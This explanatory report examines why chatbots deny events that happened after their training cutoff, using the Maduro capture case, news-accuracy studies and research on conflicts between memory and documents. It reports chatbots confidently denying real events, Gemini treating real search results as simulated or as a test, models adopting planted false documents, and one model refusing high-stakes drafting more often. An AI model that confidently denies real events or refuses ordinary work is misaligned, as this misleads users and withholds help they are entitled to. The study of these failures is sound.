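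Blair suspects that Google trained the model so heavily on tests that it came to see them where there are none. A simpler explanation, which could also be true alongside hers, is that the model may have learned to read dates beyond its cutoff as hypothetical. Apart from errors, any text about 2026 in its training data was written before 2026, so it was a plan, a forecast or a story. Reading such dates as hypothetical would have been right throughout training but wrong from the day the model was released. Nobody has tested either explanation on Gemini, and the split that van Adrichem and colleagues found between stated and implied years is at most a parallel.

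These accounts come from individual users of one company's models who chose their examples because they were odd, so they can't show how common the problem is or whether newer models share it. They suggest that giving a model the date and a search tool is not always enough, which may partly explain why chatbots deny events that have just happened. A system prompt could also include a note that training ended months ago and that the model should expect unfamiliar names and events, though none of these users reports trying that.

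## Why do chatbots deny events that have just happened?

On the morning of 3 January 2026, Donald Trump announced that American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores. The White House confirmed the operation. Forged pictures of Maduro in custody, some of them made with Google's AI tools, were circulating before any official one appeared, according to *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a fact check by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters.

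A little before nine o'clock Eastern time, the technology magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity, a search service that writes its answers with language models. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results at length. Claude and Gemini got the news right. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", said Maduro was still in power, and blamed the user's confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", and suggested that any claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

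### Old knowledge or a missed search?

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The tested version of ChatGPT had a training cutoff of September 2024, fifteen months before the raid, so it could not have learned about the raid in training.

In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blamed the technology more broadly, arguing that language models on their own are "stuck in the past" and bad at reasoning and searching, and that companies' additions to them work only some of the time. When he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Wired did, the problem was apparently gone. He took this to mean that OpenAI had patched that particular answer, which he believes AI companies constantly do without saying so.

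The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which wrote the CJR article, disagreed with Wired. It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff was probably the same on both dates. The Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when to search, and called this a "product defect" because the companies advertise live search as the feature that keeps answers current.

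The Tow Center's explanation fits the evidence better than Wired's. Claude and Gemini answered correctly even though their models also have training cutoffs. A cutoff explains why a chatbot needs to search for this morning's news, but not why it fails to search. Marcus's complaint about unreliable additions is also closer to the Tow Center's view.

But the test on 5 January doesn't prove that ChatGPT failed to search on the 3rd. By the 5th there were many more pages to find, and OpenAI may have patched the answer, as Marcus suspected. A Slashdot commenter got up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the afternoon of the raid, which fits any of these explanations. OpenAI's logs would show whether ChatGPT searched that morning, but none of these accounts includes them.

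Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, something about the question's wording or circumstances led the system to spend less computing power on it, so the answer may have relied on old data. Outsiders can't check this account. If it is right, the system spends the least computing power on the questions it is least able to answer from memory, because the more extraordinary an event is, the more a sincere question about it resembles a hoax.

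### From question to denial

A chatbot may deny a recent event for several reasons. It may not search, or it may search and find only old pages. It may find the news and disregard it. Or it may have no useful evidence and say that the event didn't happen, when it should say that it cannot know.

ChatGPT's mistake probably began with a failure to search. Live search uses computing power and makes the user wait, so most products decide automatically which questions need it, using methods the companies don't disclose. Wired's question didn't include "today" or "latest" and was worded like a history question, such as why the United States invaded Panama in 1989, so little in it indicated that a search was needed. The model also didn't know that the raid had happened only hours earlier, which was the best reason to search.

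A search can also return outdated pages. If a model searches for "President Maduro" as though he were still in office, it may get months of articles that describe him as president. Perplexity's phrase "as of late 2025" may have come from pages like these. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC, reports a more extreme case in which Copilot told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC article from 2006.

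Even when a chatbot finds the right information, it may not use it. In May 2025, the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot who the pope was. Copilot named Francis, who had died the month before, and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Gemini told Radio France that Donald Trump might win a second term, although it cited a White House page showing that he already had. These answers don't show whether the model disbelieved the page or just failed to combine it with what it had learned in training. The clearest signs of disbelief come from models' written reasoning, as when Gemini 3 concluded that real search results were simulated.

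The last mistake is to deny an event when the chatbot only has no record of it. Even without a search, ChatGPT could have answered accurately that it had no record of a raid but that one might have happened since its training ended. Gemini made the same mistake after two NASA astronauts spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked it soon afterwards why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been, and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP much the same answer.

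Chatbots now rarely decline to answer. The four assistants in the EBU study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. The study cites OpenAI research that attributes this to training and tests that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

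Developers also have good reason to train models to reject false premises, since an assistant should correct a user who asks why the Earth is flat. But the model then has to distinguish a false premise from one that is missing from its training data. A model that treats both alike will deny almost any surprising event that happened after its training cutoff.

### How far should a surprising question change the answer?

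Some initial doubt about Maduro's capture was reasonable, because foreign armies seldom capture presidents. Bayes' rule shows how far new evidence should reduce that doubt:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{event is real})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{event is not real})}$$

Suppose that, before anyone asks about it, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a foreign army has captured a particular president since the cutoff, which is odds of 1 to 9,999. People rarely ask why something happened unless it did, so say the question is 1,000 times more likely if the capture is real. The model then searches and finds three independent news reports, each 50 times more likely if the capture is real.

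| Evidence so far | Odds that the event is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| The user's question | about 1 to 10 | 9% |
| The question and one report | about 5 to 1 | 83% |
| The question and two reports | about 250 to 1 | 99.6% |
| The question and three reports | about 12,500 to 1 | 99.99% |

Going by the question alone, the event probably didn't happen. But a chatbot that replies "That didn't happen" whenever there is a 9% chance that the event did happen will be wrong about one time in eleven, and a few seconds of searching would have prevented many of those mistakes. After three reports, the event almost certainly happened.

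These figures are illustrative, and the 1,000 is the hardest to justify because pranksters and researchers also ask chatbots about events that never happened. If the question were only 100 times more likely when the event is real, it would raise the probability to 1%. Three independent reports would still raise it above 99.9%, so the decision to search matters more than the exact probability beforehand.

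The quality of the reports matters too. If all three news sites reprinted one agency's story, they would count as a single report and the probability would be 83%. The photographs circulating on the morning of the raid would have added little, because forgers could have made them whether or not the capture was real. But a model can be too sceptical. If it assumes that a forger could have produced any article just as easily, every report has a ratio of 1 and no number of reports will change its answer. Gemini 3 behaved roughly like this when Andrej Karpathy tried to persuade it that the year was 2025.

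### When is a search worth the wait?

ChatGPT also told Wired that Maduro was still in power. It had less reason to be confident about this than about the raid, since a president can leave office in many ordinary ways. Suppose that an office has a 15% chance of changing hands in any year. The chance that it has a new holder fifteen months after the cutoff is

$$1 - (1 - 0.15)^{15/12} \approx 0.18$$

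A chatbot that names the holder of a political office from memory therefore has a nearly one in five chance of being wrong, even if no user has mentioned a resignation, an election or a raid. If it names the holders of ten such offices, and the offices change hands independently, it has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong. The turnover rate may be lower for long-serving rulers, but even at 5% a year the chance of error for a single office is about 6%.

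A product could use estimates like these to decide when to search. Let s be the chance that the model's remembered answer is out of date, L the harm that a wrong answer does to the user, and c the cost of a search in time and money. Assuming that the search would find the right answer, it is worthwhile when

$$s \times L > c$$

If one wrong answer is as bad as a hundred needless searches, a chatbot should search whenever the remembered answer has more than a 1% chance of being out of date. For an office with a yearly turnover of 15%, that chance passes 1% about three weeks after the model's training cutoff. Developers usually release models months after their cutoffs, so by this rule a chatbot should look up the office's holder every time, starting on the day of its release. The capital of France hardly ever changes, so a question about it doesn't need a search.

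The rule depends on the kind of fact in question, so it works even if the model has no record of a recent change. A model without data on a minister's resignation can still classify "Who is the finance minister?" as a question about an office that changes hands. Wired's question is harder to classify because it is about an event. But the event would have removed a president, and the model had no record of it. Either fact should have been enough to prompt a search.

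### Can models tell when the evidence is incomplete?

In the first hours after an event, even a good search may find too little evidence to settle whether a claim about it is true. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise this. The researchers collected 737 world news events from November 2025 and had a language model write 4,392 claims about them, which human annotators checked. They also gathered the evidence that was online three days before each event's headline date, on that date and three days after it. They gave the models each claim with one of these sets of evidence and asked them to label the claim real, fake or ambiguous.

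The researchers scored each answer against the final verdict on the claim and, separately, against what a careful person could conclude from the evidence supplied. Under the second standard, a true claim counts as ambiguous until something confirms it, which left 84% of the claims ambiguous three days before the headline and 34% three days after it.

The table gives the accuracy of four of the 18 models in the main results. The last row shows what a program would score if it always answered "ambiguous".

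| Model | Three days before, judged by the final verdict | Three days before, judged by the evidence | Three days after, judged by the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 48% | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 52% | 67% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 45% | 24% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 41% | 79% | 50% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 34% | 84% | 34% |

Llama 3.3 70B was badly overconfident, labelling claims as real or fake when the evidence could not yet support either answer. GPT-5.2 was much better at withholding judgment and then changing its answer as evidence arrived.

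Xu and colleagues score each model three days before the headline in two ways, against the evidence and against the final verdict. They use the amount by which the first score exceeds the second to measure the model's awareness of uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B does best, with a gap of 38 percentage points, but the program that always answers "ambiguous" would have a gap of about 50 points with no awareness of uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B was right only half the time once the evidence was in, so much of its apparent caution may reflect a weak grasp of the evidence. The paper also reports a fairer measure, which scores each of the three labels separately and averages the results. GPT-5.2 had the highest early score on this measure, 64 out of 100, while always answering "ambiguous" would score about 30.

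LiveFact doesn't test whether a model decides to search, because the researchers supply the evidence. The stored evidence includes only page titles, source names and dates, not the articles. A model also loses the same mark for calling an unconfirmed claim fake as for calling it real, so the accuracy figures don't separate denial from credulity. The results therefore show that some models reach verdicts too early, but not how often those verdicts deny real events.

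### How often do chatbots give outdated answers?

The EBU study is the largest test that includes this kind of error. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 news questions. They used the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, so the models are now old. The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the answers, with little difference between the four products. The EBU study lists outdated information among the most common problems but doesn't count it separately. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office. When RTP asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 result, although the country had voted again the month before.

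Chatbots did worst on questions about fast-moving stories. Leaving aside sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Outright denials seem to have been less common. The question about the stranded astronauts, which produced Gemini's denials, had one of the lowest rates of problems, at 16%.

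The journalists began each question by asking the chatbot to use their own broadcaster's material where possible. This may have narrowed the search, so ordinary users may get different results. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% in the first round, in December 2024, to 25% in the second, although the two rounds used slightly different methods.

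When the EBU (2025) released the study, it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research organisation, presented a replication in January 2026. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports similar results.

More recent models still give outdated answers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many questions reliably but sometimes presented old information as current. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, names the five chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and dates the start of the test to mid-July 2026. On 15 September,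 DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Some answers from Gemini and Claude gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

Full Fact asked several models every day when England last won a major football trophy. On some days they correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and on others they answered 2022. The correct answer didn't change during the test, so these models had some way of reaching it but didn't always do so. This fits the Tow Center's view that chatbots are inconsistent about when they search. But a model's answers from memory can also vary, because the software may draw each answer at random from the model's probabilities.

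Two tests before the American midterm elections of November 2026 also found wrong dates and deadlines in chatbots' answers. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports an October test of seven chatbots for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated, compared with about one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. In one case, the registration deadlines Claude gave to voters in a Michigan district were later than the real ones.

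Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that an internal study had found Claude's answers there similar to those on the ordinary website. Because the study was internal, outsiders can't easily judge the dispute. NPR also doesn't separate outdated answers from other mistakes.

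The startup Forum AI found a much higher error rate in its analysis of eight chatbots. Nearly 40% of their answers about the elections contained at least one factual error, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, which relays a report in The Japan Times. The nonprofit's rate of clear factual errors was 5.1% across all its questions. The tests used different questions and different sets of chatbots, and probably different standards for what counts as an error, so neither figure is a general error rate.

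Making chatbots more willing to accept surprising news could also make them easier to fool. UA.News reports that Gemini and Copilot repeated a false accusation against a Texas candidate, taken from a video probably altered with AI, before fact-checkers had widely debunked it. Microsoft said the situation was developing quickly and reliable information was lacking when testers first asked. If so, Copilot should have said the accusation was unconfirmed.

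## What does a model do when a document contradicts its memory?

Experiments on this question seem to contradict one another. In 2021, researchers found that models often ignored a passage that disagreed with what they had learned in training, but in 2023, others found that models accepted almost any well-written falsehood. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers produced the contradicting passage, whether the model's memory was right, and the model's instructions.

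### Swapped names and fluent falsehoods

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created contradictions by swapping names in passages. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. The expected answer was Taiwan, because the test measured whether the model followed the passage. They tested T5, a Google model they had fine-tuned to answer questions from passages, and counted only questions it had answered correctly before the swap. When fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a collection of general questions, T5 still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. When fine-tuned on questions about news articles, it did so up to 75% of the time. Larger versions relied on memory more than smaller ones.

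These models could read well enough to answer from the passage. After the researchers fine-tuned them on passages with swapped names, they almost stopped giving memorised answers. How much they relied on memory also depended on the quality of the passages used in fine-tuning. This makes sense, because when those passages often lack the answer, a model does better by remembering it.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapped passages were too clumsy to be convincing. For example, a sentence about the American capital may still mention the Washington Monument after "London" replaces "Washington D.C." So they had ChatGPT write new passages supporting the wrong answer. One named Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cited a government website. The models kept their answers against many of the swapped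 passages but few of the fluent ones. ChatGPT kept its answer only 3.7% of the time when two fluent passages contradicted its memory, and GPT-4 only 8.9%.

Adding one passage that supported the model's memory raised these figures to 30% and 50%, even though two passages still opposed it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But a model with some reason to trust its memory should give weight to a passage that supports that memory, so the preference is a fault only if it is stronger than the memory's accuracy justifies. GPT-4 had answered just 51% of these questions correctly without a passage. The 8.9% doesn't measure gullibility either, because a model that abandons its memory may be correcting a mistake. In one example, a model misremembered who produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage written to contradict it named the right man.

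For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a real page that contained the answer. They then altered the answer on the page by varying amounts. When GPT-4o's memory was right and the page was wrong, it kept its answer 33% of the time and adopted the page's error 61% of the time. When its memory was wrong and the page was right, it adopted the correct answer 90% of the time.

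The models repeated small errors from a page more often than far-fetched ones. From memory, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for a particular use, while the original page gave 30. It answered 30 when shown that page and 45 when the figure was changed to 45, but went back to 20 when the figure was changed to 3, 12 or 300. Wu and colleagues also found that models were more likely to adopt the page's answer when they had given their own answer a low probability.

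### Real documents that correct real mistakes

People usually give a model documents because its memory may be wrong. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested what happens when it is. They asked models questions from six public collections, selected the ones each model got wrong, and then supplied an unaltered passage containing the right answer. On average, the open model Mixtral-8x7B corrected itself in 77% of cases, kept its old answer in 2%, and switched to a different wrong answer in 21%. Most of its remaining errors therefore came from misreading the passage rather than from keeping its original answer.

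The model was more likely to repeat a wrong answer after reading a passage if the passage also contained that answer. In one case, the model had first answered Beyoncé to a question about a Super Bowl halftime show. It then read a passage that named Coldplay as the headline act and Beyoncé as a guest, and answered Beyoncé again. For another model, Llama 2 7B, the wrong answer appeared in 9% of all the Natural Questions passages but in 60% of those that failed to change its answer.

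Invented and real conflicts therefore test different things. Researchers who invent a conflict usually start from a question the model answers correctly, so the document is false and the model's memory is often firm. Those who collect real corrections start from the model's mistakes, so the document is true and the model may never have held its answer firmly. A model that simply copied the document would do very well in the test by Kortukov and colleagues but would accept every false page in ClashEval.

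An invented passage also tends to state its claim directly and repeat it, while a real one includes other names and details that a model can confuse with the answer. Real documents can be wrong too, often for ordinary reasons such as age. An outdated page doesn't have the odd mismatches that swapping a name can create between the new name and the rest of the text.

### What the instructions ask for

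A model that answers "Taiwan" may be doing what the user wants. Sun and colleagues gave models the same facts in several kinds of task to test how much the instructions mattered. In one, the model only had to copy a sentence from a passage. In others, it had to answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone with the passage still in view, or report both answers. A final task supplied two conflicting passages, as a web search might. Contradictions barely affected copying but lowered accuracy in tasks that required knowledge.

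GPT-5.2 was influenced by both its memory and the passage it was given, even when told to use only one of them. When told to use only its memory, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with that memory, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. In one implausible passage, a dance party caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones that agreed with its memory.

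The 33.7% figure is less alarming than it looks, because GPT-5.2 didn't necessarily state a falsehood when it disobeyed the instruction and followed a plausible passage. Those passages were real and came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer.

The same problem can distort research that uses language models as judges. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with human grades on 50 answers. GPT-4o agreed with the human graders less than they agreed with one another (0.79 versus 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). It marked down one answer for repeating a passage's dangerous advice about toothache, although its task was only to check the answer against a reference.

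*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, makes a bolder attempt at reconciliation. It proposes that the quality of a document matters most when the model sees only the document, and that how well the model knows the fact matters most when it has already stated its own answer. An explicit instruction about which source to use would outweigh both. The experiments put a one-sentence falsehood before a question, such as who directed a film. The table gives the share of answers that followed the falsehood.

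| Model | Falsehood alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the document's false claim more often for obscure subjects (95%) than for famous ones (72%).

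The effect of instructions is large enough that it probably holds up. The first column is harder to interpret. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no right answer to abandon. Also, when a user states who directed a film and then asks who directed it, the question may look like a reading exercise. In the second column, the model had already stated an answer, but the prompt also told it that a new source disagreed. That warning alone could have made it more careful.

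Every document in the paper's experiments was the same kind of short assertion, so its theory of document quality rests on earlier studies. The paper also wrongly credits other researchers with the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues reported. It states that GPT-5.5 follows falsehoods about famous subjects 94.6% of the time, but in its own results that figure is for obscure subjects, and the figure for famous ones is 71.0%. The broad pattern of its results agrees with better-documented work, but the exact percentages need replication.

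### Two rates that describe a model's trust

A single figure for how often models follow documents can't show whether they do so at the right times. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, measured two rates across 27 models:

$$k = P(\text{model keeps its answer} \mid \text{memory right, document wrong})$$

$$a = P(\text{model adopts the document's answer} \mid \text{memory wrong, document right})$$

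A model that judged sources perfectly would score 1 on both k and a. A model that ignored documents would have a k of 1 and an a of 0, and one that copied them would have a k of 0 and an a of 1.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. They first asked each question on its own to get the model's answer from memory, then added a claim attributed to a document, the user or both. If the model had answered correctly, the false claim supported the wrong option the model had rated most likely, which made the claim hard to dismiss. Each question had 13 versions, covering right and wrong claims in both orders.

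Li and colleagues report a mean k of 0.31 for documents, meaning that the models gave up a right answer about two times in three when a document contradicted it. The mean a was 0.90. The models were slightly harder to mislead or correct with users' claims, for which mean k was 0.41 and mean a was 0.87. Across both sets of questions and both kinds of source, mean k ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 and mean a from 0.78 to 0.90.

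The models distinguished good documents from bad ones to some extent, since their measured k and a add up to 1.21. A model that ignored content and followed documents at random nine times in ten would have a k of 0.10 and an a of 0.90, which add up to 1. Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if its k is below 0.5 and its a is at least 0.5. Between 67% and 96% of the models fell into this group, depending on the questions and the source. A model counts as "selective" if both rates are at least 0.5, which is a lenient standard because a model could meet it by tossing a coin.

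The "documents" in this study were single sentences. Some were as bare as "The answer is bank, documents say", while others worked the answer into a fuller statement and attributed it to recent findings. The models had no date, author or argument to check, and they had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't mention a disagreement. The low k therefore shows how much an unsupported assertion can influence a model's answer, but not how models handle a full article whose reasoning they can examine.

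### How accurate do documents have to be?

The two rates determine when documents improve a model's answers. Let m be the share of questions that the model gets right from memory, and d the share on which the document is right. Assume that the model answers correctly when both are right and incorrectly when both are wrong, and that documents are equally reliable whether or not the model knows the answer. Its accuracy with documents is then

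$$d\,[m + (1-m)a] + (1-d)\,m\,k$$

This is higher than m, the accuracy without documents, only if

$$\frac{d}{1-d} > \frac{m(1-k)}{(1-m)a}$$

For a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right from memory and has the mean rates for documents, 0.31 and 0.90, the right-hand side is 0.483 divided by 0.27, or about 1.8. Documents therefore help only if they are right in more than about 64% of cases. At 64%, the results for the 100 questions are as follows, rounded to whole numbers.

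| Memory | Document | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 19 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 70 |

The documents correct 17 answers and make 17 others wrong. If the documents were right 80% of the time, the model would get 82 questions right. If they were right only half the time, it would get 59, fewer than it would without them.

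The threshold rises with the accuracy of the model's memory. If a model answers half the questions correctly from memory, documents help when they are right more than 43% of the time. If it answers 90% correctly, they must be right more than 87% of the time. So the same search results can help on an obscure subject and hurt on a familiar one. Uncertainty in the two rates affects the threshold less. For a model that answers 70% correctly from memory, any combination within the ranges Li and colleagues report puts the threshold between about 60% and 67%.

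ClashEval reports the same two rates for six models. The last column below shows the formula's result for each model, again with 70 right answers from memory.

| Model | Keeps a right answer (k) | Adopts a right document (a) | Documents must be right in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.59 | 0.90 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.44 | 0.88 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.90 | 63% |
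| GPT-3.5 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 70% |

All six models date from 2024 or earlier. A model that copied every document would have a threshold of 70%, so Llama 3 did no better than copying. Most of the variation comes from k, because all six were fairly willing to accept a correction. The results for GPT-4o are close to the mean that Li and colleagues found, even though ClashEval used longer texts and different questions.

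### What post-training changes

Li and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions. For each model, they calculated the factor by which a correct claim raised the odds of a right answer, then divided the factor for users' claims by the factor for documents' claims. A ratio below 1 means that documents had more influence than users. The average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 after post-training in the Llama family, and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Qwen3 models favoured documents more when they reasoned before answering (0.80) than when they didn't (0.89).

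The paper concludes that post-training strengthens the preference for documents, possibly because it rewards reliance on authoritative sources. The preference does strengthen relative to users, but post-training seems to have no consistent effect on how much models rely on documents overall. In the Llama 3 models, the influence of a correct document fell in three of four comparisons, and the influence of a correct user fell further. For the 70-billion-parameter model on everyday knowledge, the document's figure fell from 10.6 to 8.1 and the user's from 12.9 to 7.0. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without reasoning, both figures rose. Training against sycophancy could explain why users lose influence relative to documents, though the study doesn't test this.

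Further training can make a model more resistant. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on questions with every mixture of right and wrong claims. In the Qwen3 model, k rose from 0.18 to 0.67, and accuracy when the claims were wrong rose from 11% to 52%. But a fell from 0.92 to 0.65, so the model now rejected about a third of valid corrections. The sum of the two rates rose from 1.10 to 1.32, which means the model got better at telling right claims from wrong ones, but it also became more distrustful in general.

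Whether this is an improvement depends on how reliable the documents are. If memory is right 70% of the time, the retrained model does better than the original when documents are right less than about 81% of the time, and worse above that. A company that searches only its own well-kept manuals might prefer the original model, while the retrained one would suit a service that reads anonymous forum posts.

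Instructions are an easier way to change how much a model relies on its own knowledge. When Li and colleagues told an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning to use only its own knowledge, its k rose from 0.45 to 0.57, and it was no less likely to accept corrections. Telling it to rely only on the user lowered k to 0.33.

### Do newer models resist better?

The 27 models are now old. They include GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, but no current commercial systems. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) has the closest recent measurement of k. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.6-27B.

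The researchers began with university-level questions in health, psychology and economics and kept 86 that every model reliably answered correctly. For each question, a language model then wrote a document supporting the most tempting wrong option, without being told which option was correct. They also used two older collections of false documents. The models adopted the document's wrong answer more often than not in every set except FaithEval, whose documents openly contradict common knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their correct answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open models.

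So k was still below 0.5 on most of these questions, averaged over the five models. Luo and colleagues didn't measure a, and a model that ignored every document would have scored perfectly in their test. Their result still sets a minimum for the threshold. If k is below 0.5, documents must be right more than 54% of the time to help a model that knows 70% of the answers, even if the model accepts every valid correction. This minimum applies only to errors as tempting as the ones in this test, and the better models may well have lower thresholds.

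Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models told the user about the conflict. Studies that record only the chosen answer miss this. Only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict. Every model was much more likely to keep its right answer when it mentioned the conflict than when it didn't. This may mean that noticing a conflict helps a model resist the document's false claim, or just that models are more likely to mention a conflict when they have already rejected the document.

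Models that adopted the error usually didn't mention the disagreement. Gemini and the Qwen models sometimes pointed it out and adopted the error anyway. Gemini and the open models noted the conflict more often in their written reasoning than in their answers, so a user who saw only the answers would miss some of these warnings. The exact proportions are uncertain because a language model scored these mentions, and a language model's own memory can bias its scoring.

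When the researchers embedded the false documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet, Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 more often did the work, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Either response protects the leaflet's readers, but correcting the claim also gives the user a draft.

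### Which source should a model follow?

The ideal rule is to follow whichever source is likelier to be right on the question at hand. Let p be the probability that the model's memory is right on this question and q the probability that the document is. Suppose that they disagree and that their errors are independent. The odds that the document is right and the memory wrong, against the reverse, are

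$$\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}$$

This exceeds 1 exactly when q is greater than p. In the earlier example of a political office, the model's memory of who holds it has about an 82% chance of being right fifteen months after the training cutoff. If a ministry's page is right 95% of the time and names someone else, there is a 77% chance that the page is right, a 19% chance that the memory is right and a 4% chance that neither is. If the other name comes from an anonymous post that is right 60% of the time, the memory is more likely to be right, with a 65% chance against 21% for the post.

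A model's average accuracy is not enough to apply this rule, because a model that answers 70% of questions correctly overall may almost always be right about the capital of France and rarely be right about a village mayor. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, report that models rely on memory for facts in which they have high confidence and on the context for less familiar ones. Their experiments with artificial training texts suggest that this balance depends on features of the data that developers usually consider harmful, such as repetition within a document. Wu and colleagues improved accuracy by using the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers to help choose between its memory and the document.

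A model's confidence is only a rough guide to whether its memory is right, because it can be very sure of a fact that changed after its training ended. Plausibility is also only a rough guide to whether the document is right, since small errors can seem plausible and true reports of extraordinary events can seem implausible. Both estimates would improve if the model also considered the age of the fact, the date of the document and the track record of its source. When the memory and the document are about equally likely to be right, the model should give both answers and explain where each came from.

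## What happens inside the network when memory and document disagree?

A model's memory and the document it is given both affect the same calculation, which gives every possible next token a probability. Unless the model reasons in writing before it answers, it has no separate step for comparing the two. With open models, researchers can switch off parts of the calculation and see how the answer changes.

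### Layers and attention heads

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often use for such experiments, has 48 layers. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while feed-forward blocks process each position separately. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that the feed-forward blocks hold much of what a model learned in training. Every layer adds its results to the list it receives:

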